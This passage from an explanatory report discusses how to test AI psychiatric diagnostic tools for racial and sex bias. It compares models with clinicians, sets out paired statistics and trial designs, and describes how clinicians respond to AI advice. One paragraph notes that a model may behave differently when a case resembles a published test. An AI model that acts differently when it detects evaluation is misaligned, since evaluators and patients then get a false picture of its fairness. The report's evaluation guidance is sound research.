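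Bias can also enter before the tool reads the case. In the invented clinic, doctors never ask some Black patients about mood. If the evaluator changes those patients' race to White, the notes still contain no mood symptoms, so the tool gives the same wrong answer and passes the test.

A changed answer isn't always an error. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's White patients and 30% of its Black patients truly have schizophrenia, and that a patient's symptoms multiply the odds by four. With these symptoms, the probability of schizophrenia is 50% for a White patient and 63% for a Black patient. A well-calibrated tool that used race and had a 60% cut-off would diagnose only the Black patient.

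The tool's developer would need to know the true rates, though, and nobody has measured them without interviewers who could see the patient. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan had the same problem with ADHD. They argued that a 50–50 split between women and men is the wrong standard if the disorder isn't equally common in both, so they used the sex ratio among 2,257 adults diagnosed with ADHD. But if clinicians miss women with ADHD, that sample contains too few of them, and a tool that matches its sex ratio will miss them too. The safest rule is to treat a change in diagnosis as a failure unless the developer can justify it with evidence that doesn't come from clinicians' diagnoses.

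A patient's race can also be relevant to whether a fear of the police is a delusion. An evaluator should keep such cases in a separate set and have clinicians judge each changed answer, because counting the changes doesn't show which are biased and which are reasonable.

Written cases don't test how a chatbot interviews patients. A chatbot that chooses its own questions might ask women about mood more often than men, or end the interview sooner with someone who writes in African American English. To test this, an evaluator could write a fixed set of facts about a patient, have an actor or another program answer the chatbot's questions from those facts, and change only the patient's name or dialect between interviews. The evaluator would then compare the chatbot's questions as well as its diagnoses.

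Finally, a model may behave differently because a case looks like a test. A short, tidy description that begins with the patient's race resembles the published examples in the model's training data. The 50 clinician-written pain cases had been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on them. An evaluator can reduce the problem by using the clinic's own notes, with identifying details removed, and putting the name or race where it appears in a real record. If a tool treats the groups equally in published cases but not in these notes, the evaluator should trust the result from the notes.

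## Comparing clinicians and AI on the same cases

A tool whose answers change with a patient's race may still be less biased than the clinicians it would assist or replace. To find out, an evaluator needs a human baseline, meaning clinicians' measured performance on the same task for each patient group. The best way to get one is to give clinicians and the tool the same cases and score both against the same reference diagnosis.

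### Why published figures can't serve as the baseline

The pooled odds ratio of 2.07 for schizophrenia diagnoses in Black and White Americans mixes clinicians' errors with any real difference in illness, because it counts diagnoses. An evaluator who quotes a published figure like this one saves effort but can't separate the two.

A published error rate can mislead because it depends on how hard the cases were. Suppose doctors are biased only in ambiguous cases, where their false positive rate is 30 percentage points higher for Black patients. In a hospital where half the cases are ambiguous, the overall gap is 15 points. If a developer tests a tool with the same bias on cases of which only a fifth are ambiguous, the gap is 6 points. The tool then appears less than half as biased as the hospital's doctors, although it is equally biased.

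Published results also conflict, so a company could choose whichever one made its tool look best. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid. They also cite an experiment on back pain in which the patient's sex affected recommendations for antidepressants and mental health referral only when the clinician was a woman.

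In their eating disorder audit, McCalla and colleagues compared their models with published patterns in clinicians' diagnoses, so the results can't show whether clinicians reading the same cases would have been more or less biased than the models.

### Choosing the clinicians and the conditions

The clinicians in the baseline should resemble those the tool would work with. *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* compared four language model tools with three professions on a description of a person with depression. Among family doctors, 86% recommended seeing a counselor, compared with 53% of psychologists and 49% of psychiatrists. Claude recommended it 80% of the time, less often than the family doctors but far more often than the psychiatrists. Pooling the three professions would produce an average that doesn't represent any of them.

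In the newest direct comparison, *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 clinicians at three German hospitals and ten language models judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present in three simulated interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. Three senior psychiatrists provided the reference ratings. They rated each interview separately and then agreed on every symptom, which took about three hours per video.

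The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were right about 72% of the symptoms, and the clinicians averaged 68%. But the clinicians watched the videos, while the models read transcripts. Nine of the symptoms, such as blunted emotional expression, depend on seeing the patient. GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" 63% of the time, compared with 4% for individual clinicians. Without those nine symptoms, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the schizophrenia interview rose from 60% to 66%.

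Comparing an AI tool that reads transcripts with clinicians who see the patients in person is reasonable if a clinic plans to use the tool this way. But the comparison doesn't show who judges the same evidence better. To test that as well, an evaluator can have some clinicians work from the transcripts.

The time clinicians are given needs the same attention. Lenz and colleagues gave them the length of the video plus 15 minutes, which is closer to ordinary work than an unlimited session. Most developers don't report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmark reports for AI models that interpret images, and found that 49 gave a human baseline but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited,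 what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. The same details would suit reports on a psychiatric tool, along with results for each patient group.

An average does not show how much clinicians differ. In the German study, individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from 36% to 89%, and GPT-5.1 ranked at the 64th percentile. Bias can also vary between clinicians. If the invented clinic's doctors wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 20% of Black patients on average, all 20 doctors might have a rate of 20%, or ten might have a rate of 8% and the other ten a rate of 32%. Tool A's rate of 12% would be lower than every doctor's rate in the first case, but lower than only half of the doctors' rates in the second. The evaluator should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

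Most of the German clinicians (71%) were also still training as psychiatrists, and only three board-certified clinicians rated the schizophrenia interview. The study therefore can't show how a model compares with experienced psychiatrists.

### Hiding the purpose

Clinicians who know that a study is about racial bias may answer more carefully than they do at work, which would make ordinary care look fairer than it is. Dumesnil, Cortaredona and colleagues (2012) reduced this risk in *General Practitioners' Choices and Their Determinants When Starting Treatment for Major Depression*, a telephone survey of 1,249 French family doctors, whom they recruited without naming the topics of the surveys. Each doctor heard only one of eight versions of a case, which differed in the patient's sex, social class and severity of depression, so no doctor could compare a man with a woman.

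An evaluator can also mix the test cases with ordinary ones and truthfully describe the study as research on diagnostic accuracy. At the end, the evaluator can ask participants what they thought the study was testing and separately analyze the responses of those who guessed correctly. An ethics committee would need to approve the incomplete description, and the evaluator should tell participants the full purpose afterward.

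Diagnoses that clinicians made in ordinary practice avoid the problem, because nobody was taking part in a study. But those clinicians met the patient, and their notes may state the diagnosis. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator would have to give the tool only what was in the record before the diagnosis.

### Direct comparisons on trauma and depression

Clinicians sometimes focus on a patient's past trauma and overlook the patient's actual disorder. In *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They used answers that 232 mental health professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers, gave in an earlier study. Each professional read two short cases, one of obsessive-compulsive disorder and one of substance use disorder.

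In one of the two cases, the patient had also been in a serious car accident or been sexually assaulted after the symptoms began. Neither case justified a PTSD diagnosis. In January 2025, the researchers gave the same material to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3, running each version 20 times per model.

| Main diagnosis correct | Professionals | Four models together |
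|---|---|---|
| OCD, patient in a car accident | 64% | 100% |
| OCD, patient sexually assaulted | 46% | 91% |
| Substance use disorder, patient in a car accident | 93% | 100% |
| Substance use disorder, patient sexually assaulted | 84% | 99% |

Three of the four models were right every time. The fourth, Llama, chose PTSD in 15 of 40 answers when the patient with OCD had been sexually assaulted, though it was still right more often (63%) than the professionals.

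The models did less well when they rated the likelihood of PTSD from 1 to 7. For the OCD patient who had been sexually assaulted, their average rating was 5.65 and the professionals' was 5.78. When the case included no trauma, every model's rating was about 1. The models therefore overrated PTSD almost as much as the professionals did, but usually still ranked OCD first. A tool that shows clinicians a score for each disorder would pass this bias on to them.

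The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each figure for the models comes from 160 answers, but four models produced them by repeatedly answering two versions of one case, one about a man and one about a woman. The researchers also compared professionals with models only on the cases that included trauma. Some professionals might have missed the OCD even if the description hadn't mentioned trauma, and this comparison would count their mistakes as bias. A better measure is how much accuracy falls when the trauma is added, calculated separately for each group. The study tested bias about trauma, so it can't show whether either group's diagnoses vary with race.

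In *Identifying depression and its determinants upon initiating treatment*, Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023) used the French survey as the human baseline for a test of ChatGPT. In June 2023, they gave the eight versions of the case to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each. The doctors had been less likely to prescribe antidepressants to women than to men (odds ratio 0.75). When they did prescribe them, they were more likely to add psychotherapy for white-collar than for blue-collar patients (odds ratio 1.58). Neither model's recommendations differed significantly by sex or class.

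GPT-4 recommended psychotherapy alone in 39 of 40 answers about mild depression, and psychotherapy with medication in all 40 answers about severe depression. It clearly treated patients with the same severity alike. But all eight versions of the case describe the same few symptoms, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would treat women and men alike in other cases.

The comparison with the doctors is less fair than it looks. Only 4.3% of the doctors chose psychotherapy alone for mild depression, compared with 95% or more of the models' answers. But the doctors said what they would do, while the researchers asked ChatGPT what a doctor "should" suggest. The doctors also answered in late 2011, and 91% of them said a lack of insurance coverage for psychologists was a barrier to referral. In mild cases, about 60% would have given psychological support themselves, an option ChatGPT wasn't given.

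Borrowing a baseline from an earlier survey can also introduce errors. Levkovich and Elyoseph report that 72.9% of the doctors were female, but in that survey 72.9% were male.

These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Among newer studies, Young and Matthews tested recent models and varied patients' race and sex, but they studied pain and did not include clinicians. Lenz and colleagues included clinicians and fairly recent models, but the same actor played all three patients, so they couldn't compare patient groups. None of these studies shows whether a current model is less racially biased than clinicians when diagnosing mental disorders.

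### Direct comparisons in general medicine

Two studies from other specialties varied race and included a human baseline. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2023) took 19 published cases from cardiology, emergency medicine, rheumatology and dermatology and changed the patient's sex, race or social class. It gave each version to ChatGPT-4 and Bard and compared their replies with clinicians' answers in the original studies.

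The chatbots' recommendations sometimes changed with the patient's gender or race, though not always in the same way as the clinicians'. For severe acne, 43% of clinicians recommended the drug isotretinoin for a man and about 24% for a woman. Both chatbots put it first for the man but not for the woman. For a heart attack case, ChatGPT-4 recommended clot-dissolving treatment only for the White man.

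The researchers saved only each chatbot's first response to each version, so they could compare only a single answer from each chatbot with a percentage of clinicians. A chatbot that recommended isotretinoin 43% of the time, regardless of the patient's gender, would still give a man and a woman different answers in about half of such trials (2 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 49%). The study therefore can't distinguish bias from random variation.

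*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) addressed that problem by running each prompt 25 times. The human baseline was an earlier experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, in which 222 medical students and residents rated the pain of one Black and one White patient, then judged 15 statements about biological differences between races, 11 of them false. Deb and Rodman gave the same tasks to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and told the models each trainee's age, sex and training year to create a "twin" for comparison.

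Pain ratings didn't differ significantly between Black and White patients, or between the models and the trainees. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%. Raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give a Black patient a high pain rating, and the researchers found no difference in this effect between people and models. They were very unlikely to detect one for GPT-4, though, because the odds ratio comparing it with the trainees had an interval from 0 to more than 1,300.

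### Why the AI may look better than it is

Models may have been trained on the cases used to compare them with clinicians. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, gave nine models two cases from an earlier study, in which only 33% of leading international psychiatrists had diagnosed both correctly. All the large models diagnosed both correctly, while the small ones mistook the subtler case for depression. Both cases were already public, so they may have been in the training data. Two cases are also too few to establish expertise, since a model that was right 70% of the time would get both right about half the time.

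Evaluators can prevent this by using new cases. Young and Matthews wrote six that were unpublished when the models were tested on them, and Lenz and colleagues filmed new interviews. New cases can still be tidier than real ones. Wislocki and colleagues' cases contained everything needed for the right diagnosis, which suits a model that matches text to criteria. Real patients leave things out and contradict themselves. Lokadjaja and colleagues warn that a model trained on clean, idealized data may not work on real records.

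The conditions of a survey can also make clinicians look worse. A doctor who reads a paragraph about a patient can't ask the patient a question or call a relative, and nothing happens if the answer is wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. People or machines may do badly because of how they were given the task, even if they have the ability it is meant to measure. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that machine learning has lacked an agreed way to measure human performance for comparisons with machines.

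A survey that uses written cases can hide clinicians' bias as well as their skill, because the cases already contain the answers to questions that clinicians may not ask Black patients. Clinicians will then appear fairer than they are in practice, and a fair tool will seem to offer less improvement than it does. If a chatbot will interview patients itself, testing it on written cases can also make it look fairer than it would be in practice.

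Evaluators can compare clinicians and chatbots as interviewers by having actors play patients. Lenz and colleagues briefed an actor for about an hour on each disorder and let the interview develop without a script. Clinicians rated the realism 8.2 out of 10 on average. An evaluator could teach a Black actor and a White actor the same facts and have clinicians and the chatbot interview each of them. Schizophrenia matters most for this question but would be the weakest part of the test, because clinicians rated the authenticity of that performance lowest (7.1).

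### How much 200 patients per group can establish

Suppose the invented clinic tests tool A on 200 White and 200 Black patients who don't have schizophrenia, according to a blinded panel. The clinic's doctors wrongly diagnosed schizophrenia in 10 of the White patients (5%) and 40 of the Black patients (20%), a gap of 15 percentage points. The tool wrongly diagnoses it in 12 White patients (6%) and 24 Black patients (12%), a gap of 6 points.

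The uncertainty in that figure comes from all four error rates. The variance of each is the rate, multiplied by one minus the rate, divided by the number of patients. If the doctors' and the tool's answers are independent, the four variances add up:

(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 200 = 0.00185

The square root is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, or 8.4 points, so the gap narrows by between about 1 and 17 points. With 100 patients per group, the interval would run from about −3 to 21 points, so the test couldn't rule out that the tool widens the gap.

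The calculation ignores a useful fact, which is that the doctors and the tool judged the same patients. Some patients are hard for both, so their errors overlap. A paired analysis counts how often only one of them was wrong:

| | Both wrong | Only doctors wrong | Only tool wrong | Neither wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 White patients | 5 | 5 | 7 | 183 |
| 200 Black patients | 18 | 22 | 6 | 154 |

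As in McNemar's test, only the patients whom one got wrong and the other got right affect the difference. In a group of n patients, if only the doctors were wrong about b of them and only the tool was wrong about c, the difference has this variance:

variance = [b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n²

Adding the two groups' variances gives 0.00097, about half the earlier figure. The interval for how much the gap narrows becomes 3 to 15 points. An evaluator would need about 380 patients per group to get the same precision without pairing.

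Greater precision doesn't correct for mistakes that the panel shares with the doctors and the tool. Pairing also improves precision most when the tool and the doctors are wrong about the same patients, so the gain may be largest for a tool trained on the doctors' own diagnoses.

The gap also doesn't show who benefits. Eight of the nine points come from fewer wrong diagnoses of Black patients, and one comes from more wrong diagnoses of White patients. The paired interval for the reduction for Black patients is about 3 to 13 points, so the tool almost certainly helps them. For White patients, the change could be from 2 points better to 4 points worse.

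This test can't show that the tool meets a pass mark that allows a rise of at most one point in any group. Even if the pass mark allowed three points, the evaluator would need a margin of error below about two points, which would take roughly 580 White patients without schizophrenia.

The sample is even less adequate for measuring missed cases. If 20% of patients have schizophrenia, a group that includes 200 patients without it will have about 250 in total, and only 50 of them will have it. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 50 people has a margin of error of about eight points. A study this size could easily miss a serious difference between the tool and the doctors in how many ill patients they overlook.

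These margins are accurate only if the diagnoses are independent, but one doctor's mistakes tend to resemble each other. Suppose ten doctors each diagnosed 20 of the Black patients, and the correlation between mistakes by the same doctor is 0.05. The variance of their error rate is then 1.95 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.05), and the margin of error on the doctors' 20% error rate rises from 5.5 points to 7.7. To account for this, the evaluator can resample the data many times, drawing doctors as well as patients at random, and measure how much the result varies.

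Lenz and colleagues resampled their clinicians in this way, but they had only three interviews, so their intervals account for variation among clinicians but not among patients. They also chose GPT-5.1 for the main comparison because it had done best on those same interviews, and they acknowledge that this inflates its score. An evaluator should choose the model and its settings on one set of cases and compare it with clinicians on another.

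## Testing clinicians who use the tool

Scoring clinicians and a tool separately doesn't show what happens when clinicians use the tool. Even if the tool is equally accurate for every group, care can be unequal if clinicians accept its advice more readily for some patients than for others.

Suppose the invented clinic's doctors start using the always-right model. On their own, they wrongly diagnose schizophrenia in 40 White patients and 160 Black patients, and the model's diagnosis differs from theirs in all 200 cases. If they accept the correction for three-quarters of the White patients but only a quarter of the Black patients, 10 White patients and 120 Black patients will still have the wrong diagnosis. Both groups have fewer wrong diagnoses than before, but the doctors now misdiagnose 12 times as many Black patients as White patients, up from four times.

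A dermatology experiment had a similar result. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The doctors named up to three possible diagnoses, saw a suggestion from an image classifier and could then revise their answers. The classifier was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy on light and dark skin. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of the primary care doctors' leading diagnosis from 13% to 22% on images of the main diseases, but widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly.

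Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may not know which of the tool's suggestions they can rule out on dark skin. Whatever the reason, the same tool affected generalists and specialists differently, so evaluators should test a psychiatric tool with the clinicians who will use it.

### Accepting the same advice for different patients

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians respond differently to AI advice depending on the patient in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Each physician saw either a White man or a Black woman, chosen at random, speaking the same script, and then answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment.

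After answering each question, the physicians consulted GPT-4 and could change their answers. They all read the same prepared advice for the first two questions and could ask GPT-4 anything they liked for the last two. They knew the study was about AI advice, but not that it compared patients by race and sex.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The gains were almost identical, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, and Goh and colleagues did not expect physicians to do better with the Black woman. They suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

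The trial was too small to establish that the gains were equal. If the standard deviation of physicians' gains was 0.8 questions, which is plausible for a four-question test, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points. Every physician also received GPT-4's advice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer.

The results may not apply to psychiatry or to later models. Guidelines define a right answer for chest pain, and GPT-4 received a text summary that stated an abnormality physicians had to spot on a heart tracing. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an urgent stress test instead of the emergency department.

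Hospitals can also look for unequal responses in their own records by comparing override rates, meaning how often clinicians reject a system's advice. Across 5.1 million electronic alerts at one Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 82.3% of those for Black patients and 81.3% of those for White patients. These figures are reassuring, but equal override rates can hide unequal care. Suppose a tool and a clinic's doctors disagree about 100 White and 100 Black patients, and the tool is right about 60 in each group:

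| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors reject the tool's advice when it is right | 12 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Doctors reject the tool's advice when it is wrong | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| All rejections | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 24 | 72 |

The doctors override the tool 40% of the time in both groups, but they end up with three times as many wrong diagnoses for Black patients. An evaluator can detect this difference only with a reference diagnosis that shows when the tool was right.

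### When the advice itself is biased

A biased tool can also mislead clinicians who would otherwise treat patients equally. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency. For each one, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as White or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

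Some participants received no advice. The others received advice from a language model that the researchers had either trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men, or left unbiased. The advice was either a recommendation, such as calling the police, or a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

Without advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for African American men than for White men (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.17). With biased recommendations, the odds ratio was 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25). The ratio for the other participants was 1.55, so clinical training gave little protection. With biased flags, the clinicians' ratio was 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65), not significantly different from 1.

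The intervals for recommendations and flags overlap, so the experiment is better evidence that biased recommendations cause harm than that biased flags are safe. The two formats differed more clearly in how closely clinicians followed the advice. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that they did so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. The summaries stated the man's race directly, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that conveying it through a name or an accent instead might have revealed bias in the participants' unaided decisions.

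Flags also weaken good advice, so they are not always the better choice. When the model was unbiased, its recommendations multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by 1.57. In the invented clinic, the doctors make more mistakes with Black patients than tool A does, so replacing recommendations with flags would probably leave more of those mistakes uncorrected.

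Explaining an AI model's advice to clinicians may not protect them from its bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure using an AI model's ratings. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each rating. Healthcare Dive reports that a systematically biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that the explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

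The order of the buttons on the screen can affect doctors' choices. When Groh and colleagues moved the option to replace the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often. An evaluator should therefore test the same screen that clinicians will use.

### Trials in mental health care

Most research on AI decision support in mental health uses written cases. A 2026 review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 14 studies of language models for decision support. Thirteen used written cases, and the other was a simulated training exercise.

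In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 primary care physicians a description of a patient with psychiatric symptoms and an AI recommendation about treatment or referral. Physicians were more likely to change their decision if the AI's recommendation differed from it, especially if the AI recommended treatment. If physicians accept advice to treat more readily than advice not to, a tool may be better at correcting missed depression than wrong diagnoses of schizophrenia.

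Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to assess four children's records each, two with an AI tool and two without. The researchers deliberately included records on which the tool was wrong. Accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that was not significant. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. These last two results are fragile because the reported percentages imply only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Clinicians were about as confident when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

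*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect in a real clinic. The researchers used a model to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt among patients at neurology clinics in Tennessee. They randomly assigned each visit by a high-risk patient to a pop-up alert or a small icon in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to screen for suicide risk at 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon.

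That trial can't show whether clinicians responded equally to alerts about different groups. The records listed only 17 of the 561 patients as Black and gave no race or ethnicity for 228 others. A clinic that wants to measure fairness has to collect patients' race and ethnicity before the trial begins.

### Designing a trial for fairness

The practical question is whether patients in each group receive more accurate diagnoses when clinicians use the tool. To answer it, an evaluator should:

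1. Randomly assign clinicians, not patients, to work with or without the tool. Clinicians who have used it may carry its habits over to patients they assess without it.
2. Ask every clinician for a provisional diagnosis and then a final one. Clinicians with the tool see its advice in between, while the others simply review the case again. This separates the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.
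3. Have a blinded panel diagnose patients from both arms of the trial, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.
4. Report sensitivity and the false positive rate for each patient group, with and without the tool.
5. Report how often clinicians reject right and wrong advice for each group, and separate advice to add a diagnosis from advice to remove one.

Some clinics won't accept a design in which half their clinicians never get the tool. They can use a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site begins with usual care and the sites switch to the tool in a random order. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes one for a suicide risk model in three large health systems. The evaluator has to allow for changes over time, because visits with the tool tend to come later than visits without it.

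A trial in real clinics has to be large. Suppose tool A reduces the doctors' gap in false positive rates from 15 percentage points to 6, and each doctor's mistakes are correlated as in the earlier clustering example. The trial would need about 700 patients without schizophrenia from each racial group in each arm to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If 20% of patients have the disorder, that is about 3,500 patients altogether. Two panelists spending half an hour each on every case would need 3,500 hours in total.

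A simulation is a cheaper first step. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent adjudicators judged diagnoses from 260 simulated consultations. After adjustment, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. An evaluator could use the same design for psychosis, with actors of different races playing the same patient. If clinicians reject the tool's good advice more often when the actor is Black, the clinic can address the problem before it puts patients at risk.

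### Why agreement rises after launch

Once clinicians use a tool every day, their diagnoses are no longer an independent check on it. Suppose the invented clinic adopts a tool that has the same error rates as its doctors but makes its mistakes independently of theirs. Before launch, the tool and the doctors agree on 708 of 1,000 Black patients. After launch, the doctors switch to the tool's answer for half of the other 292, and they are as likely to switch when the tool is wrong as when it is right.

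Agreement rises to 854 patients, and the tool's sensitivity measured against the clinic's records rises from 57% to 79%. But the doctors still misdiagnose 180 Black patients. The vendor could cite the higher agreement as evidence of improvement, and a developer who trained the next version on these records would pass on the tool's mistakes.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Limbic Access, a chatbot that people use to refer themselves for talking therapy in England's National Health Service (NHS). The chatbot adds the patient's most likely problems to the health record before the first assessment. In a survey by the chatbot's maker, 131 clinicians reported that assessments were easier and less stressful with this information. The survey didn't measure whether their diagnoses were correct,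 and a clinician who has read the chatbot's suggestion can't make a fully independent diagnosis.

Software that only takes notes can also change the data. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports on a study of primary care notes for 20,302 adults. Notes that AI scribes drafted from recorded conversations contained more psychiatric symptoms, but clinicians who used scribes were less likely to diagnose or treat depression. A diagnostic tool tested on older notes might behave differently on notes drafted by scribes, so a clinic that introduces scribes should test the tool again.

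### What to monitor

A clinic shouldn't rely on its clinicians to notice a tool's mistakes. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in which doctors treated patients with a fictitious disease whom an AI had misclassified. The doctors tended to keep trusting the AI even when the treatment results contradicted it. The clinic therefore needs evidence that the tool hasn't influenced:

- **Diagnoses made without the tool.** For a small random share of patients, such as one in 20, the clinic can run the tool without showing anyone its answer. Walsh and colleagues tested their model silently in this way before launch, and a clinic can continue afterward.
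- **Blinded re-diagnosis.** A panel should regularly diagnose random samples of patients assessed with and without the tool.
- **Changes of diagnosis.** If later clinicians change schizophrenia to bipolar disorder more often for Black patients, the original diagnoses may have been wrong. A low rate of change is less informative.
- **Complaints by patient group.** These can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but patients who expect a hospital to ignore them may not complain.

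The record should also store the clinician's first diagnosis, the tool's answer and the final diagnosis in separate fields, because evaluators need all three to calculate override rates.

The clinic should decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Blinded re-diagnosis shows more errors with the tool than without it in any group, beyond the agreed tolerance | Halt |
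| The vendor changes the model, prompt or software | Halt until the new version passes the paired-case test |
| Clinicians reject right advice much more often for one group | Change the training or the screen, and halt if the difference persists |
| One group's rate of a diagnosis jumps | Re-diagnose a sample of those patients promptly |
| Agreement rises but accuracy in the blinded sample does not | Stop using the clinic's records to evaluate or retrain the tool |

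Frequent checks create false alarms. If a clinic tests for a difference every month at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. With small samples, the clinic can also miss a real problem. If a quarterly sample includes 50 Black patients without schizophrenia, a false positive rate of 12% has a margin of error of nine percentage points. The clinic can combine results from several quarters, using a sensitive threshold to start a review and a stricter one to halt the tool.

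Halting the tool can also cause harm if patients return to doctors who make more mistakes than it did. The threshold for halting should therefore be based on a comparison between the tool and the sample diagnosed without it. If an update caused the problem, the clinic could return to the previous version.

### Tools that change who reaches care

Some tools affect fairness mainly by changing who sees a clinician. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) studied about 129,400 referrals to 28 NHS talking therapy services in England. Half of the services had added the chatbot Limbic Access to their websites, and the researchers matched each with a similar service that used an ordinary web form. In the three months after launch, referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and 6% at the others.

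The rise was larger for some minorities, at 31% for people from ethnic minorities, 30% for bisexual people and 235% for nonbinary people. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy* gives figures from the version published in 2024, which were 29% for ethnic minorities and 179% for nonbinary people. These percentages can be large because few people from a group used the service before. For example, a rise from 20 to 67 nonbinary people would be an increase of 235% but only 47 people. The researchers all worked for the chatbot's maker. Services also chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so the matched services may have differed in other ways.

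Self-referral doesn't always improve access for minorities. In *Improving access to psychological therapy*, an evaluation of an early service in Newham, London, Black people made up 22.2% of those who referred themselves and 15.9% of those referred by a family doctor. But *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that many ethnic minority groups in South London were less likely to refer themselves than White British people. A chatbot might remove some barriers to self-referral, but an evaluator would have to check this locally.

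A chatbot that is equally accurate for all its users can still miss more cases in a group that has less access to it. Suppose a chatbot detects depression in 80% of users who have it, whatever their race. If 30% of White people with depression and 15% of Black people with depression use it, it will detect 24% of cases among White people and 12% among Black people. An evaluator should therefore estimate how many people in each group need care, as well as the chatbot's accuracy among its users.

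More referrals may not lead to more treatment. Wigmore reports in *City academic authors Nature Medicine article* that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, called for research on whether better access brings good treatment and outcomes for everyone. Suppose 100 people from ethnic minorities used to refer themselves to a service, and 40 started treatment. If a chatbot raises referrals to 131 but only 30% of them start treatment, about 39 people will be treated. To detect this, the service must count how many people in each group start the chat, finish it, attend an assessment, begin treatment and recover.
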